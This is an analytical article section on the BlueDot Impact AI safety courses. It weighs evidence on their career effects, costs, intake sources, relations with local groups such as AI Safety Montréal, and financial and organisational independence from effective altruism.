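### Effects on careers

At the end of the summer 2021 round, Erwan first tried to measure whether the course changed people's careers. On the feedback form, participants estimated how likely they had been to pursue a career in AI safety before the course and how likely they were now. The average estimate was 57.5% for before the course and 68% for after. He asked for both estimates at the end because he thought applicants might exaggerate their interest to get a place. But people who have just enjoyed a course may misremember how doubtful they were beforehand, and half the participants did not answer.

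Some participants turned away from AI safety careers. One wrote that, after playing with the idea for five years, they now felt much more certain AI safety was not the career for them. An organisation that exists to staff AI safety would count that as a loss, but an EA group that helps people choose a cause could count it as a success.

In 2024 BlueDot Impact published a more ambitious study of the 342 people who got places on the alignment course of early 2022. Staff used application forms and CVs to judge who was already working on AI safety when they applied. To find out who was doing so two years later, they checked LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts, and sent a survey in January 2024.

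| Situation | People | Share of 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety when they applied | 18 | 5% |
| Started later, with no such plans when they applied | 20 | 6% |
| Started later, having already wanted to | 85 | 25% |
| Not working on AI safety full-time in 2024 | 219 | 64% |

In total, 123 people were working on AI safety roughly full-time by 2024. That is 36%, although BlueDot published it as 37%.

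BlueDot believes that most of the 20 people who hadn't planned to work in AI safety would not be in the field without the course, but in its conclusion it credits the course with all 20. Some of them had intended to do something else, but others hadn't planned a career yet. The lack of a plan is weak evidence that they were uninterested in the field, because they had just applied for a course on AI alignment.

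At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000, or about £7,500 for each of the 20. If only 11 of them owe their careers to the course, the fewest that could count as "most", the cost is just under £14,000 each. Both figures are well below BlueDot's current career transition grants, which average about $63,000. BlueDot says the course also helped the other 85 find good roles sooner, but not how much sooner, so that benefit is hard to value.

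The study's biggest problem is that it has no comparison group. ChatGPT came out between the two counts, and AI safety had far more jobs by 2024, so some of the 105 new entrants would have entered the field anyway. Staff could have looked up the 108 applicants who did not get places. If a quarter of them had also ended up in AI safety, the course probably made little difference to most of the 105. If hardly any had, BlueDot's claim would look stronger, though the rejected applicants were presumably weaker when they applied.

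No study of this course could show that separation helps, because Erwan and Bernardi ran it at EA Cambridge, months before BlueDot existed. If the results are as good as BlueDot thinks, they are evidence that a course can do well inside an EA group. BlueDot has not published a comparable study of any later round.

In 2023, the funder Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Five named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course, while 82 named a university group and 66 named 80,000 Hours, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), written by a member of the funder's staff. The staff member more recently asked Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, about his own influences. He listed seven, with his university's EA group first, and did not include the first AI Safety Fundamentals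 course, which he had completed.

The survey probably undercounts the course. Most of the influences date from 2020 to 2022, when few people had taken it, and the funder found some of the respondents through organisations that do this kind of recruiting. Some university groups also taught the same curriculum. Adam Kaufman, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives much of the credit for his career to Harvard's AI safety group, where he started in an AI Safety Fundamentals reading group. The survey would presumably count him under "university group". It also doesn't separate EA groups from AI safety groups, so it can't show which kind works better.

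BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". It doesn't define an impactful role or explain where the figure comes from. Thomas-Walters (2026) criticised BlueDot for this in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a review of 17 programmes. None of the 17 had published a comparison with people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their results.

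Bernardi doubts that anyone can measure a course's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the course. In *How educational courses help build fields* (2024), he argued that people take a course because they are already interested in the subject. Thomas-Walters thinks programmes could get a reasonable estimate cheaply, because they already score applicants and could compare those who just got in with those who just missed out. The two groups should be about equally able, and researchers could find most of their later jobs online.

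BlueDot's own records suggest that a study could compare applicants just above and just below the admissions cut-off. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, analysed a later round for BlueDot. Of the participants with the highest application rating, 14% submitted a high-quality project, against 12% of the others, and their attendance was no better. If the ratings predict so little, applicants on either side of the cut-off are probably similar. BlueDot also has many more applicants than most of the programmes Thomas-Walters reviewed, several of which are too small to study alone. But rejected applicants can read BlueDot's curriculum for free, join a local course or apply again. Many of the comparison group would have learned the same material, so the study could underestimate the curriculum's effect.

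Commenters objected that a few outstanding people may do most of the good, and that a comparison of borderline applicants would miss them. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding people are also the most likely to get into the field without help. Another difficulty is that a graduate may take a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled. None of the 17 programmes had published evidence on this.

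Better unpublished evidence may exist. Kidd said Coefficient Giving had investigated the impact of MATS in detail without publishing the results, and he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees.

### Who the courses reach

Supporters of separation expect a course without the EA label to attract people whom an EA group would put off. BlueDot has not published how many of its students had ties to effective altruism, before or after the split. The closest evidence is on how applicants heard about the courses.

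Jones found that 60% of the people BlueDot accepted onto its March 2024 alignment course had come on someone's recommendation. The EA community accounted for 20% of everyone accepted, and 80,000 Hours for another 15%. More than a year after the split, about a third of students still came through effective altruism or an organisation that grew out of it. The true share may be higher, because another 20% came through unspecified referrals, some of which may have come from effective altruists.

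BlueDot was also much more likely to accept people from these circles. It accepted 58% of applicants from 80,000 Hours and 63% of those from LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, but only 14% of those from LinkedIn adverts. None of the few students from the adverts submitted a high-quality project, and a third dropped out, about twice the average rate. Jones suggested that applicants from 80,000 Hours and LessWrong were more likely to share BlueDot's framing of AI safety and to have thought about how they could contribute. These applicants may be better students, or BlueDot may find it easier to see promise in people who already think the way it does. BlueDot's staff judged both the applications and the projects, so these figures don't show which explanation is right.

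Jones's early figures for the next round, in June 2024, suggested that LinkedIn adverts were at least ten times as cost-effective as before. BlueDot Impact's *Learnings from advertising on LinkedIn, Twitter, Politico* reports that paid marketing brought in about 15% of the people accepted onto the August 2024 governance course. Earlier governance rounds had relied entirely on recommendations and unpaid publicity. Many of the new students may have had no contact with effective altruism, but that is a guess. When BlueDot Impact surveyed applicants who said they had heard of its courses on LinkedIn, 26 of the 51 who replied had seen someone else's post and 15 had seen an advert. It did not ask who had written the posts.

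The students did get older. In 2021 the median age of those who filled in the feedback form was 24, whereas in 2024 BlueDot Impact described its typical alignment student as a working professional, usually with several years of experience. This is probably a gain, because university groups are badly placed to reach such people. But the change was partly due to BlueDot choosing professionals. In March 2024 professionals attended an average of 7.6 sessions and undergraduates 5.9, and Jones planned to keep favouring professionals and start favouring PhD students. An organisation with EA in its name could have made the same choice, though it might have had fewer professionals to choose from.

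AI safety was also becoming better known. The Coefficient Giving staff member thinks that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, and that newcomers now more often find it directly. BlueDot would therefore probably have attracted more outsiders after 2023 under any name. In 2021, though, it might have struggled without the movement. Bernardi recalls that effective altruists had spent years promoting AI safety while offering few ways to learn about it, so demand had built up by the time the first open course began.

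### The central course and local groups

A large online provider could weaken local groups even if its courses are good. In 2025 an organiser of AI safety groups in Hungary complained that whenever someone proposed a local course, others, including grantmakers, asked why they didn't "just send people to Bluedot".

The organiser admired BlueDot and thought most people should still take its courses unless they had a good local group. But BlueDot was then accepting only 28% of applicants to its alignment course and 47% to its governance course, and the organiser had met promising people it had turned down. Jones had too, and said that some applicants got in only on their third or fourth attempt. Local organisers can also introduce newcomers to the right people in a city like Brussels, and they learn how to run things themselves. BlueDot, for example, grew out of EA Cambridge, and ML4Good, another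 AI safety training programme, grew out of a French student group.

Erwan agreed with much of this. He described BlueDot as "still a tiny 6-person team" and said he would welcome a rival, since Adidas and Puma had made each other better. A researcher was less persuaded, thinking that most people who recommend BlueDot mean its reading list, which anyone can use. The researcher added that AI safety is mostly not a local problem, and that newcomers might be more likely to take it seriously if they first meet it in the best course available. Someone who had run a group in Australia and New Zealand and taught for BlueDot expected local groups to be most competitive at top universities and in places such as Washington and Brussels.

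When a commenter asked whether local groups or BlueDot gave better value, the organiser guessed that the best local groups might beat BlueDot but doubted that anyone had studied this rigorously. One volunteer project had supported courses for about 400 people for the cost of a Zoom account, not counting the volunteers' time.

The number of local courses suggests that BlueDot has helped existing groups more than it has displaced them. BlueDot counted roughly 100 student groups running their own versions of its courses in its *Case for support 2024-2026*, including groups at Cambridge, Harvard, Oxford and Stanford. These groups often used old versions of the curriculum and spent hundreds of hours on administration, so BlueDot planned to give them access to its platform in 2025. But the count can't include groups that never started because someone told the organiser not to bother.

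AI Safety Montréal scheduled two courses on BlueDot's curriculum for late 2026. The AGI Strategy course has room for 10 to 12 people and meets on five Monday evenings from 23 November to 21 December. The Frontier AI Governance course takes 12 people and meets on six Tuesdays from 17 November to 22 December. Participants read at home and then meet in person for three hours. The AGI Strategy group can hold its discussions in French. The governance course uses readings that BlueDot updated in September, so old material isn't a problem there.

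BlueDot provides guidance for independent groups like these. The Montréal organisers choose their own students and tell applicants that theirs is "not an official BlueDot cohort". Neither course is due to finish before 21 December, so there are no results yet. The courses have 24 places at most, so they add very little to BlueDot's numbers, but all the participants live near enough to keep meeting afterwards.

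Local groups that share a curriculum risk sharing its gaps. In 2024 BlueDot removed agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act, from its alignment course. A commenter on Bernardi's article thought this was reasonable for beginners but was tempted to write a separate course for people who wanted the theory. Local organisers could write such a course themselves, but they would lose much of the time they saved by borrowing the curriculum.

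### BlueDot's independence

BlueDot hires its own staff and designs its own courses, and there is no sign that EA Cambridge has had any control over it since BlueDot became a company in June 2023.

The months before that are less clear. InfluenceWatch's *Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)* lists BlueDot as one of nine organisations in the "ecosystem" of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities whose other projects included CEA and 80,000 Hours. If BlueDot began there, that would explain how it operated for ten months without a company under its own name. It would also mean the team left one effective altruist host for another. But InfluenceWatch is a secondary source, and its list may describe an arrangement that ended years ago.

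BlueDot has been much less independent financially. Until late 2025, it seems to have got nearly all its money from one funder, which gives an organisation good reason to stay close to that funder's priorities, even if it can spend the grants as it likes. BlueDot's move from alternative proteins towards AI and biosecurity suited a funder focused on catastrophic risks. The funding may have prompted the move, or BlueDot and the funder may both have reacted to the same progress in AI. The money BlueDot has raised since late 2025 could have made it far less dependent on that funder, but whether it has depends on who the unnamed donors are.

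The funder also supports many of the organisations around BlueDot. The Coefficient Giving staff member lists BlueDot among the team's biggest grantees, along with MATS, CEA and 80,000 Hours, and the team funds university groups too. So a student could join a university group, get careers advice from 80,000 Hours, take BlueDot's course and go on to MATS, all funded by Coefficient Giving. Each organisation has its own managers, but if the funder is wrong about what AI safety needs, all of them may repeat the mistake.

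BlueDot also still looks for staff through the movement. In July 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed four BlueDot vacancies, including head of talent and leader of its career transition grants, plus an open application. This is weak evidence of a special tie, because the board also advertised jobs at Google DeepMind. The backgrounds of the people BlueDot hires would be more informative, but it has not published a breakdown.

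The reading list for AGI Strategy draws on the same network. The core readings that AI Safety Montréal lists include two essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, one by Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, and a document from Coefficient Giving. Effective altruists wrote much of the introductory material on AI safety, so even a course with no ties to them would probably use some of it. BlueDot also assigns dissenting views. Its governance course includes Nora Belrose's case against pausing AI development and an exercise in making the best case for a view you disagree with.
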